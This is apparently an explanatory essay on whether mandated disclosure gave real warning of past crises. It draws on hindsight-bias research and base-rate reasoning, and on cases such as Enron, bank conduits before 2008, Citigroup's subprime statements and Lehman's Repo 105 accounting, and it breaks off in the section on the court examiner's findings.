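# Did Mandated Disclosure Warn of Industrial and Financial Crises? The Historical Record and What It Suggests for AI Transparency

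## What disclosure rules require and how a disclosure could give warning

Mandated disclosure is information that a law or regulator requires an organisation or person to report to the public, to investors or, in confidence, to an agency. Listed companies publish accounts, banks publish figures on their risks, nuclear plants report equipment failures to a regulator, and a few recent laws put a similar duty on the largest AI developers. The filer is whoever must report, and the recipient is whoever the report goes to.

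Legislators tend to write disclosure rules after something has gone wrong. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014) gives American examples, from the Securities Act of 1933 through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. By one count, reported in The American Prospect, the US federal government adopted 133 disclosure policies between 1996 and 2005. Part of the hope behind such rules is that someone outside the firm will see trouble early enough to act. So after a bank failure or a plant explosion, people ask whether anyone would have known in time if the law had required the firm to report. For a disclosure law to give warning, several things have to go right after it passes, and they differ with the kind of report.

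### Kinds of disclosure

| Kind | What the filer reports | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts and risk statements | Profits, debts and the dangers that managers see for the business | Investors |
| Bank risk reports | Capital, exposure to losses, access to cash | Markets and bank supervisors |
| Event reports | Something that has already gone wrong, such as an equipment failure or a near miss | A safety regulator |
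| Hazard inventories | Which dangerous substances are on a site, and how much | Local emergency planners and fire services |
| Transaction records | Sales or shipments of a controlled product | An enforcement agency |

The recipients of a disclosure have different powers. An investor can sell shares but cannot close a factory. A fire service that receives a chemical inventory can plan an evacuation but usually cannot control how the owner stores the chemicals. A safety regulator or an enforcement agency can often suspend a licence.

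Event reports are filed after a failure, so they give warning only when that failure is a precursor, meaning a smaller event that contains part of the sequence leading to a later accident. A hazard inventory lists only what is on the site, so a site with a perfect safety record and one close to disaster may file identical inventories.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) distinguishes mandatory reports from voluntary reports, which an agency or professional body invites, and from citizen reports, which come from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. In its survey of other industries, health care's reliance on voluntary reporting left incidents missing and the remaining data hard to compare. A legal duty to report helps with both problems, at least for the incidents the law covers.

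### The warning chain

A warning has to get through six steps between a hazard and a timely response. In an invented example, a city requires the owners of apartment blocks to report lift faults, and in one block the lift's brake is wearing out.

1. The filer knows. A mechanic on a routine visit notices that the lift stops a little below the floor, and he tells the owner's office. If he misses it, or writes it in a logbook that nobody in the office opens, the owner has nothing to report.
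2. The rule covers it. The lift stops six centimetres low. If the city wants to hear only about errors of ten centimetres or more, the owner can stay silent and break no law.
3. The report is true. The owner writes that the brake is wearing. "Levelling adjusted" would be accurate about the mechanic's afternoon and useless about the brake.
4. It reaches someone with power to act. The form goes to the lift inspectors, who can take a lift out of service. In a badly organised city it goes to the office that keeps rent records.
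5. That reader picks it out. The inspectors receive four thousand forms a year, most of them about dead bulbs and sticky buttons, and somebody has to see that this one is different.
6. The reader acts in time. The inspector shuts the lift down before the brake fails.

The last step depends on lead time, the time between when a report could have been read and when the harm occurred. If the form arrives five weeks before the brake fails, an inspector with an eight-week backlog will come too late, even though the mechanic, the owner and the clerk all did their jobs.

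Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time, and suppose the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a warning gets through is then 0.8 multiplied by itself six times:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, about one hazard in four gets a timely response. At 90% per step, the figure is 53%. For four hazards in five to get a timely response, each step would have to succeed about 96% of the time. The 80% rate is an illustration and isn't based on measurement.

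If five steps in a chain each succeed 95% of the time and the sixth, such as the inspector's reading of the forms, succeeds 20% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 15% of the time. Making the five good steps perfect would raise that to only 20%, while doubling the inspector's rate to 40% would raise it to 31%. A legislature that responds to every accident by requiring a fuller form may be trying to improve a step that already worked.

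In practice the steps are not independent, and this can raise or lower the share of warnings that get through. An owner who skips inspections probably also fills in forms carelessly, so the failures concentrate on the same buildings and leave other buildings' reports intact. If the same 20% of hazards defeat every step, 80% of warnings get through. The share falls when success at one step causes failure at another. If the city lowers its threshold from ten centimetres to two, the rule covers the worn brake, but inspectors receive more forms about safe lifts than they can handle. An owner who knows exactly how bad the brake is also has the most reason to describe it vaguely. If the failures overlap as little as possible, six steps that each fail 20% of the time stop every warning. The same six success rates can therefore let through anywhere from 0% to 80% of warnings, and they let through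 26% if the steps are independent.

The calculation also assumes a single report. A hazard that lasts for years can be reported several times, and if three reports each have an independent 26% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 60%. But later reports usually come from the same owner on the same form to the same office, so the true figure is likely to be lower. A tenant's own call to the inspectors may add more than another year's form because it bypasses the owner.

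### What disclosure does besides warn

Even if one of the six steps fails and the lift falls, the city's rule may still have done some good in ways that depend on fewer steps.

Owners elsewhere in the city may have replaced worn brakes early to avoid having to report them. This deterrence can work even if no inspector ever reads a form, as long as owners believe that somebody might. After the accident, the tenants' lawyers can use the form to prove that the owner knew about the brake. A false form fails to give warning but may well strengthen the lawsuit. US securities law also uses disclosure to hold people accountable. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, disclosure rules have been one of its three main federal tools since 1933, along with antifraud liability and substantive regulation.

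Disclosure can also help people learn from past incidents. Dixon and Frase describe how incident data allow investigators to find root causes and trends. An engineer who reads ten years of lift forms might find that one model of brake wears out early. That finding would come too late to prevent the first accident but in time to warn people who ride in other lifts with the same brake, so whether it counts as learning or warning depends on which accident one considers.

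*Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (Craswell 2013) draws a related distinction in consumer law between static disclosures, which help buyers choose better among products already on sale, and dynamic disclosures, which give sellers a reason to improve their products. A rule can fail at one of these purposes and still achieve the other. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung 2013) cites evidence that some chemical companies began to cut toxic pollution once they had to disclose it, before the public or the press had reacted.

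Deterrence also distorts the historical record. When a reporting rule scares firms into fixing their hazards, no disaster follows and nobody writes up the case. Famous accidents therefore overrepresent the cases where disclosure failed. Studying them also invites hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known.

### When disclosure works

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examine how often disclosure rules achieve what their designers want. They studied fifteen American disclosure systems and three international ones, and found some costly failures and some clear successes. They began as sceptics and, by their own description, ended as pragmatists.

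Their explanation rests on what they call the action cycle. People receive new information, understand it and change what they do; the firm notices the change and responds by reducing the risk. *Governance by Transparency*, the book's first chapter, describes how the rollover ratings that Congress ordered for cars were meant to work this way. Buyers would see a simple five-star rating and choose safer cars, and makers of top-heavy vehicles would lose sales and redesign them. The cycle works only if the information becomes part of how both users and disclosers already make decisions. Information has no effect if it arrives at the wrong time or in a form that people cannot use when they decide.

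One of their failures is a literal warning system, the colour-coded ranking of terrorist threats that the Bush administration introduced in 2002. Each rise in the level left millions of people unsure what to do, and many came to ignore the warnings. In terms of the warning chain, the message reached people but gave them no action to take. Weil, Graham and Fung later wrote that governments should look for a tool other than disclosure when experts have no agreed measure of the risk, nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or the agency lacks the capacity to run the system.

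Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2010) are much more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they argue that failure is built into the technique, because success takes an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by law-makers, disclosers and the people who receive the information. Their reasoning is similar to the arithmetic above. Much of their evidence concerns readers. A software company hid an offer of $1,000 in its licence agreement, and nobody claimed the money for four months, by which time the software had been downloaded 3,000 times. A study they cite found that roughly one person in a thousand scrolled through the terms of online contracts, for a median of 29 seconds.

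They also describe what they call the accumulation problem. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed an excellent mortgage form, but borrowers receive it in a stack of at least fifty. Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture, because each new mandate uses up a little more of it and no law-maker is responsible for the whole.

This argument applies only partly to warnings. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write about lay people who face an unfamiliar choice, such as a loan or an operation, perhaps once in a lifetime. A lift inspector reads forms for a living, with training and a routine, and can telephone the owner with questions, so we can infer little about her from their findings on unread contracts. The accumulation problem does apply to her, because her day has a fixed length and each additional category of report leaves less time for the others.

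The two have critics even on the kinds of disclosure they discuss. Craswell agrees with about 85% of their argument but objects that they never say what would count as success, and that any disclosure fails if the standard is high enough. The legal scholar Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, accepts that disclosure seldom turns people into careful deciders but rejects the conclusion that lawmakers should presume against it. He cites a study of Starbucks in which posting calorie counts cut the calories in the average purchase by 6%, though customers' knowledge of the counts did not improve significantly. He recommends testing disclosures one by one.

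Mine safety provides a test of that kind. In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about finance, that requires mine owners registered with the US securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. The federal mine inspectorate had published the same records on its website since 2000, so the provision required companies to repeat information that was already public.

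Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines belonging to the 151 affected companies with mines whose owners do not file with the securities regulator, before and after the law. Citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the comparison mines, and injuries by 13%. Labour productivity also fell slightly, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The two groups had followed similar trends for the ten years before the law and had reacted similarly to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine. These figures come from a working paper. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), reports effects in the same directions.

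The citation result is more reliable than the injury result because inspectors write the citations, while mine operators report their own injuries and may have become more reluctant to do so. Disclosure seems to have worked partly through investors. Share prices fell by 0.41% on average after a company announced an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue for especially serious hazards, and mutual funds cut their holdings in the same quarters.

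The mines that had to make these filings became safer, even though the filings gave no one earlier warning of danger. The inspectorate typically posts its results within 24 hours, whereas a company has four business days to announce an imminent danger order. Anyone looking for signs of another disaster like Upper Big Branch would have done better to check the inspectorate's website, which ranked 54,506th among American sites by traffic in 2015.

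## Telling a real warning from one that only looks like one afterwards

After an accident like the one at Upper Big Branch, anyone can search the inspectors' records for entries that pointed to it. They will nearly always find some, because inspectors also write citations at mines that never have a disaster. It is harder to tell whether someone who read those entries beforehand could have distinguished this mine from the others. Hindsight bias distorts that judgment, and psychologists have tried to measure how strong the bias is.

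### What knowing the outcome does to a reader

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff started this research with experiments he published in 1975, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003) reprints that paper. He gave students at two Israeli universities a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible endings. One group estimated how likely each ending was. Four other groups read the same text plus a final sentence that presented one ending as true. Each group got a different ending, so three of the four read something false. These four groups also estimated, from the passage, how likely each ending had been.

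Students who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among those who read no ending. In all 24 such comparisons Fischhoff made across the events, students gave an ending a higher chance when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

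He also asked the students to rate how much each fact in the text had mattered, on a seven-point scale. One sentence in the Gurkha passage says that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who were given no ending rated it 4.3, those told that the British won rated it 5.8, and those told that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.1. For disclosure, this may be the more important result. An investigator who reads a company's filings after its bankruptcy is in the same position as the students who were told an ending, and a footnote may seem important to him only because he knows the company failed.

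Asking people to ignore the ending hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 new students the endings and asked them to answer as if they had not known, and they still rated the ending they were given 9.2 points more likely. Another 94 students had to guess what people ignorant of the ending would have said, and they made nearly the same error. In a related study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union and later tried to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. So a witness who tells an inquiry that he foresaw the crisis may be sincere and wrong, and a dated memo is better evidence.

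Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a case closer to industrial accidents. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording with slides. Some heard a committee in Duluth consider whether to pay a drawbridge operator through the winter, when the bridge stood idle. The operator could raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. The rest heard almost the same testimony at a trial, after the city had hired no operator, the river had flooded a bakery, and the bakery had sued. Participants were told that an operator cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the precaution paid for itself only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

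Of the students who judged beforehand, 24% would have hired the operator, while 57% of those who judged after the flood held the city responsible for not hiring one. Both versions included a memorandum from the city's own disaster commission, which explained that debris under the bridge could cause a flood and recommended that the city consider an operator for the winter. Even with that warning, three quarters of the students who judged beforehand thought the risk too small to justify hiring one.

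Kamin and Rachlinski concede that the sample was small, that the students decided alone and not as a jury, and that a trial invites blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. They also tried a remedy in one version of the trial, where the judge reminded listeners that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways the events could have gone. This instruction made no real difference, and 56% of that group still held the city liable.

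### How strong the bias is

Hindsight bias is modest when averaged over many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and called the overall effect small, a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 and found a standardised difference of 0.39, which is about the same size. With a difference of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it do. General-knowledge questions produced larger effects than real events and case histories, so the bias in accident reports may be weaker than the average. Studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than the others.

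Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's experiments have given mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated his second experiment, which asks people to ignore the ending, with 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures, but the summaries of the failures are so alike that they may describe the same Brazilian data. About 95 other studies support the bias, so it is probably real, but its size varies, and one cannot correct an accident report by subtracting the effect Fischhoff found.

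Hindsight bias seems to be worse when the outcome is harmful. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023) reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, who judged the harm more probable and the person responsible more negligent after a harmful outcome than after a neutral one. Accident inquiries always begin with a harmful outcome, so they may be prone to the same bias.

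Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their past perspectives might reduce it. An experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* offers some support for this. Under hindsight instructions, participants rated the known outcome 59% likely on average, then lowered their rating to 49% when the experimenters asked for a foresight judgment. If people can adjust that well, part of the bias may come from how they understand the question.

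### Signals and noise

In *Judgment and Decision Making*, a collection of his papers, Fischhoff credits the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) as a strong influence on his first project. Wohlstetter asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States although American codebreakers were reading much of Japan's diplomatic traffic. She distinguished signals, the pieces of evidence that point to a particular danger, from noise, the mass of other evidence that arrives with them, much of it irrelevant and some of it pointing elsewhere.

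Weeks before the attack, for example, the Americans decoded a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. Read alone, it looks like a plan for a bombing raid. But Tokyo was also asking about ships and defences in other places, from the Philippines to the Panama Canal, and an analyst who raised the alarm over every such request would have raised it all around the Pacific. Investigators later blamed the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals that were buried in this traffic, but as Wohlstetter wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

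Regulators' files contain far more noise than signal, and how much more depends partly on how rare the disaster is.

### A base-rate example

If 10 of 1,000 reporting firms will fail next year, the base rate, meaning the share of reporting firms that fail, is 1%. A warning sign, such as a worrying phrase in the annual report, might appear at 8 of the 10 firms that will fail and at 99 of the 990 that will not.

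| | Will fail | Will survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Sign absent | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Someone who studies only the 10 firms that failed finds a warning phrase in 8 of their reports and concludes that the disclosures foretold the trouble. Someone who reads all 1,000 firms' reports in advance finds the phrase in 107 of them, and only 8 of those 107 firms go on to fail.

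- Sensitivity is the share of bad outcomes that the sign precedes, here 8 / 10 = 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which the sign appears anyway, here 99 / 990 = 10%.
- Predictive value is the share of signs that the harm follows, here 8 / 107, or about 7%.

A false-alarm rate of 10% sounds tolerable, yet 93% of the alarms in this example are false, because the harmless firms outnumber the doomed ones by 99 to 1. In general,

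predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

which here comes to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099). Suppose a better sign caught all ten failures. Its predictive value would rise only to about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would do much more and raise it to about 45%. For rare disasters, a rule that makes safe firms' reports look safer may therefore be worth more than one that catches the last few dangerous firms.

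A sign that is followed by failure 7% of the time can still be useful, because firms with the phrase fail more than seven times as often as firms in general. Whether to act on it depends on what acting costs. By the rule in the drawbridge study, a precaution that costs a tenth of the harm isn't worth taking at 7%. A telephone call that costs a thousandth of the harm is worth making to all 107 firms, provided it has a fair chance of preventing the failures. The same report can therefore make it reasonable to ask questions but not to close the plant.

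The table also shows that an investigator who judges all ten failures without psychological bias can still overrate the sign because he never read the other 990 reports. Hindsight bias is a separate problem, and reading all the reports doesn't remove it.

### Fraud by hindsight, and the reply

American courts have to separate real warnings from hindsight whenever investors sue a company whose share price has collapsed. In 1978, in a case about Chase Manhattan Bank, Judge Henry Friendly rejected a shareholder's complaint as "fraud by hindsight" because it took bad news from the bank's later annual reports and alleged that it belonged in the earlier ones. *Fraud by Hindsight* (Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort, 2004) examines the doctrine that grew from the phrase. Judges now routinely tell investors that a later loss does not prove an earlier statement was a lie. Investors need evidence from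 the time of the statement, such as an internal memo that contradicts it.

The rule is sensible, but it will let some managers who did know escape liability. The memo is usually inside the company, and since 1995 federal law has generally kept investors from demanding such documents until a judge lets the suit go forward.

Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts and scholars have worried so much about hindsight bias that they neglect what outcomes can prove. A bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision, as a simple example shows. If 100 of 1,000 plants are careless, and a careless plant has a 5% chance of an explosion in a given year while a careful one has a 1% chance, then on average 5 careless plants and 9 careful ones will explode that year. A plant picked at random beforehand has a 10% chance of being careless, but a plant that exploded has about a 36% chance. An explosion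 should therefore raise suspicion a good deal, though most of the plants that exploded in this example were careful.

The excuse that Wohlstetter's analysts and the Duluth committee had does not cover everyone who missed a warning, because some people had the warning explained to them. The presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 found that engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had argued against the launch the evening before, because of the cold. They made their case without knowing the outcome, to people who could have stopped the countdown, so their objection was not a warning only in hindsight.

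### Four tests for a warning

The following sections cover only cases where something went wrong, so the doubts above apply to all of them. A report counts as a real warning here if it passes four tests.

1. *On record.* The information was in a report, a filing or a dated document before the harm occurred. Recollections don't count, for the reason that the Nixon study gives.
2. *Specific.* It pointed to the hazard that caused the harm. A general statement that business involves risk is true of every firm.
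3. *Distinguishable.* It stood out from comparable reports that led to nothing. This is the test that needs the other 990 firms, and investigators often have no count of them. Where the count is missing, the honest verdict is that nobody knows.
4. *In time.* A reader with power to act had enough lead time to do so.

A case that fails a test can still show where the system broke down. A missing record, for example, may mean that no rule covered the hazard. The Duluth memorandum was on record, specific and in time. It probably fails only on distinguishability, because it also listed car accidents and boat collisions, and the river had never risen as high as the new bridge. Changing the city's reporting rules would not have helped much.

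### Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had hidden debts in off-balance-sheet vehicles, separate legal entities whose borrowings did not appear in its own accounts. It had also counted expected profits from long-term contracts as income immediately. Most people saw its collapse as a case of concealment.

Malcolm Gladwell argued instead, in the New Yorker article *Open Secrets* (2007), that Enron's public filings had revealed a great deal but hardly anyone had taken the trouble to understand them. He drew on the law professor Jonathan Macey, whose *Efficient Capital Markets, Corporate Disclosure, and Enron* (2004) argues that disclosure achieves little unless skilled intermediaries interpret it. Gladwell's best evidence is that a few people had read the filings closely. In 1998 a group of business students at Cornell University analysed Enron for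 a class, wrote that it might be manipulating its earnings, and recommended selling the shares. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil, a Wall Street Journal reporter, showed that Enron would have made a loss in the second quarter of that year without gains it had not yet received in cash.

Both analyses were on record, and both relied on public documents. Enron's annual report for 2000 even had a note about its dealings with partnerships run by one of its senior officers. But in November 2001 Enron restated its accounts back to 1997 and removed nearly $600 million of profit, so anyone who had relied on the earlier figures had been using false ones. Gladwell and Macey are right about the readers, but the claim that everything was in the filings goes too far.

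The doubts were also fairly specific. Weil found that the profits were not cash, which is close to the weakness that brought the company down, although he did not predict bankruptcy.

It is much less clear whether Enron stood out. Weil's article covered several energy traders that used the same accounting. The students' report is famous because Enron failed, and a fair comparison would include every "sell" that such classes have recommended, which Gladwell does not attempt. Statistical screens for suspicious accounts also flag many honest firms, as a later section describes. More disclosure might have made Enron harder to pick out. Gladwell reports an estimate that summaries of its roughly 3,000 special-purpose vehicles would have filled 120,000 pages.

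Readers had time to act. The students wrote more than three years before the bankruptcy, and Weil almost fifteen months before. The investor James Chanos read Weil's article, went through the filings and began betting against Enron in November 2000. His bet is the strongest evidence that an outsider could have seen trouble coming, because he risked money without knowing the outcome. An investor who had made the same bet on the students' advice in 1998 would have seen the share price rise for more than two years. The securities regulator could have demanded better accounts, but a Senate committee's staff found in 2002 that the regulator had reviewed none of Enron's annual reports after the one for 1997.

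There is good evidence that Enron's filings contained a readable warning from the autumn of 2000, but little evidence of one before that. Even in 2000, a careful reader could tell from the filings that Enron's profits were doubtful, but not how much it owed.

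## Bank exposures the accounts left out before 2008

After Enron, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards, tightened its rules on off-balance-sheet vehicles. Yet by July 2007 one kind of vehicle, sponsored mostly by commercial banks, owed investors $1.3 trillion, and the large American sponsors showed little of it on their balance sheets. The warning chain broke at its second step, what the rule covers, because the banks knew about these vehicles but the rules generally let them leave the debts out.

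### How a conduit worked

The vehicles were called conduits. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied nearly all of them from 2001 to 2009 and describe a structure that works roughly like this:

1. A bank sets up a separate company whose only business is to hold financial assets.
2. The company buys loans or securities, such as bundles of mortgages, that take three to five years to pay off.
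3. It raises the money by selling commercial paper, which is a short-term IOU, usually for 30 days or less. The buyers are mainly money market funds, which want something very safe.
4. When the IOUs fall due, the company repays them by selling new ones.
5. The bank promises to repay the investors if the company cannot.

The bank's promise made the paper attractive, but it also meant that losses on the assets would come back to the bank. Banks preferred liquidity guarantees, which in theory covered only a temporary shortage of buyers. The bank could refuse to pay if the assets had defaulted, but the contracts usually defined default by a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers in arrears. Since the paper fell due within days or weeks, investors could nearly always get their money back before the assets counted as defaulted.

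Regulators required banks to hold far less capital when they gave a conduit a liquidity guarantee than when they held the same assets on their own books. Acharya and colleagues estimate that conduits earned banks about 0.1% of assets a year, while the capital required to hold those assets directly would have cost 0.4%, so the business would have lost money without the lighter treatment.

### The accounting tests

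Two accounting standards determined what went on the balance sheet. FAS 140 set the rules for whether a firm that handed over assets for cash had sold them or only borrowed against them. FIN 46R, which the FASB issued in final form in December 2003, set the rules for when a firm had to consolidate a vehicle, adding the vehicle's assets and debts to its own. A bank could avoid consolidating a conduit by selling the conduit's expected loss (the chance of default multiplied by the loss if default happens) to someone else.

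Suppose a conduit holds $10 billion of highly rated assets, with a 0.2% chance of a default that would wipe out half their value. The expected loss is 0.002 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $10 million. The bank sells $10 million of notes to an outside investor, who agrees to take the first $10 million of any losses. The investor bears the expected loss, and the whole conduit leaves the bank's balance sheet. If the assets later lose 5% of their value, or $500 million, the investor loses $10 million and the bank, through its guarantee, loses the other $490 million.

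These proportions are realistic, since Acharya and colleagues cite an industry estimate that such notes covered about 0.1% of conduit assets. A warning would have had to describe the bad outcome rather than the average one used in the accounting test.

Citigroup, then one of the largest American banks, restructured two conduits in this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet. At the start of 2007 its conduits had issued $93 billion of paper, slightly more than the $91 billion of core capital the bank held to absorb losses. Citigroup described the restructuring in its annual filing, and the rating agency Moody's published reports on each conduit. But a reader who looked only at the balance sheet would have missed this exposure.

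### The run of August 2007

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the central bank's rate. Investors refused to renew the paper, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

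Nobody who held conduit paper with a liquidity guarantee lost money, and only 2.5% of all conduit paper had defaulted by the end of 2008. Banks did not publish their losses on the assets, so Acharya and colleagues assumed loss rates of 5% and 15%. They estimated that sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion and outside investors lost between $1.7 billion and $5.2 billion. The totals are guesses, but sponsors bore about 97% of the loss under either assumption.

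Shareholders seem to have learned about the exposure late. From January to July 2007, banks with large conduits did no worse on the stock market than other banks. In the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a bank with no conduits, and over the whole month they fell 2.3 points more. Some investors may not have understood the guarantees, while others may have understood them but thought the assets safe.

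The ratio of conduit paper to capital would also have been an unreliable warning sign. Deutsche Bank had a higher ratio than Citigroup (125% against 102%), but it survived the crisis without state capital, while Citigroup needed a government rescue.

Europe offers a rough test of whether better accounts would have helped. European banks that had adopted international accounting standards had to put their conduits on the balance sheet, but most of their regulators still required little or no capital against them, and the banks kept sponsoring conduits. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had $69 billion of conduit paper and $31 billion of core capital. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for any other asset, and banks there sponsored no conduits. Two countries are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that capital rules influenced these banks much more than having to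 report the assets on their balance sheets.

### Citigroup's $13 billion

Citigroup had made similar promises to a second kind of vehicle, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). A CDO holds a pool of assets, here mostly securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), and sells claims on the pool in layers. Investors in the top layer, called super senior, are repaid first, and bankers considered that layer the safest. By mid-2006 at the latest, Citigroup was keeping the top layers of most subprime CDOs it created. Some CDOs instead funded their top layer by selling commercial paper, and Citigroup gave these a "liquidity put", a promise to buy the paper if demand for it collapsed.

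In July 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, sued Citigroup over its public statements about its subprime exposure. The complaint (SEC, 2010) lets readers compare what Citigroup told investors with what its investment bank held.

| Date in 2007 | What Citigroup told investors | What its investment bank held |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 27 July | $13 billion, down from $24 billion at the end of 2006 | More than $50 billion |
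| 1 and 15 October | Slightly less than $13 billion | About $55 billion |
| 4 November | About $55 billion | About $55 billion |

Senior managers had the missing figures. A document for a meeting on 10 July listed $14.7 billion of super senior layers and $24.5 billion of liquidity puts. According to the document, the investment bank left them out of its own analysis because it considered the risk of default "extremely small". So Citigroup knew the size of the exposure but badly misjudged the danger. Part of the reported fall from $24 billion also came from Citigroup packing some unsold mortgage assets into new CDOs and keeping the top layers, which it did not count.

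While staff were drafting the October announcement, an officer of the investment bank pointed out that listeners might think $13 billion was the total. A member of the investor relations team replied that there was no choice, because Citigroup had never discussed the super senior layers before. The officer then suggested cutting the passage about highly rated layers so that nobody would ask. In the final script, Citigroup said it kept most of these layers but gave no amount.

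These are allegations. Citigroup paid $75 million to settle the case without admitting or denying them, according to a summary from NYU.

The SEC did not charge Citigroup for its silence in April 2007, and the alleged misstatements begin only on 20 July. When it reported first-quarter results, the bank gave no figure for its investment bank's subprime exposure, and nobody on the earnings call asked for one. No rule required Citigroup to publish that figure, but once it gave one, it had to avoid misleading people. A company may therefore run less legal risk by saying nothing than by giving a partial answer, which is a bad incentive in a system meant to produce warnings.

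If Citigroup had published an accurate figure in July, investors would have had it fifteen weeks earlier, and those considering its shares and bonds could have stayed away. Earlier disclosure would have helped the bank less, because it already owned the top layers and could not withdraw its promises to buy the CDO paper. By mid-September it had bought about $25 billion of that paper, and in November it estimated its fourth-quarter losses at $8 billion to $11 billion.

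### A Repo 105 trade, step by step

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 set off a worldwide panic, used the accounting standard FAS 140. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan with the securities as collateral, and banks normally record it as one.

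FAS 140 allowed an exception when the borrower gave up effective control of the securities. Part of the test was whether the borrower had received enough cash to buy replacements if the lender failed to return them. In an ordinary repo the borrower has enough, because the lender holds back only about 2% of the securities' value. Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, reasoned that this was too little cash for it to keep control, and recorded a sale. Employees called the trade Repo 105. A version that used shares, with at least $108 of shares for every $100 of cash, was called Repo 108.

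A hypothetical bank with $400 billion of assets, $380 billion of debts and $20 billion of equity has a leverage ratio (assets divided by equity) of 20.

1. A few days before the quarter ends, the bank transfers $42 billion of government bonds, receives $40 billion in cash and agrees to buy the bonds back. It takes the bonds off its balance sheet and adds the cash, plus a $2 billion claim for the extra bonds. It records no new debt.
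2. It uses the $40 billion to repay other short-term debts. The quarter ends, and the bank reports its figures.
3. About a week after the first trade, it borrows $40 billion elsewhere and buys the bonds back.

| $ billion | Before | After step 1 | Quarter-end | After buy-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 100 | 58 | 58 | 100 |
| Cash | 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Claim for extra bonds | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
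| Other assets | 290 | 290 | 290 | 290 |
| Total assets | 400 | 400 | 360 | 400 |
| Recorded debts | 380 | 380 | 340 | 380 |
| Leverage | 20 | 20 | 18 | 20 |

The table leaves out the interest. On the reporting date the bank still owes $380 billion but reports $340 billion. If it had recorded an ordinary repo, leverage would have risen to 22 after step 1 and returned to its original 20 once the bank paid off its other debts.

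### What the court examiner found

After the bankruptcy, the court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, found that Lehman had used these trades since about 2001 and greatly increased them after mid-2007, when investors began pressing investment banks to cut their leverage. His figures use Lehman's own measure, net leverage, which excludes some assets, such as securities held as collateral, and divides the rest by tangible equity.

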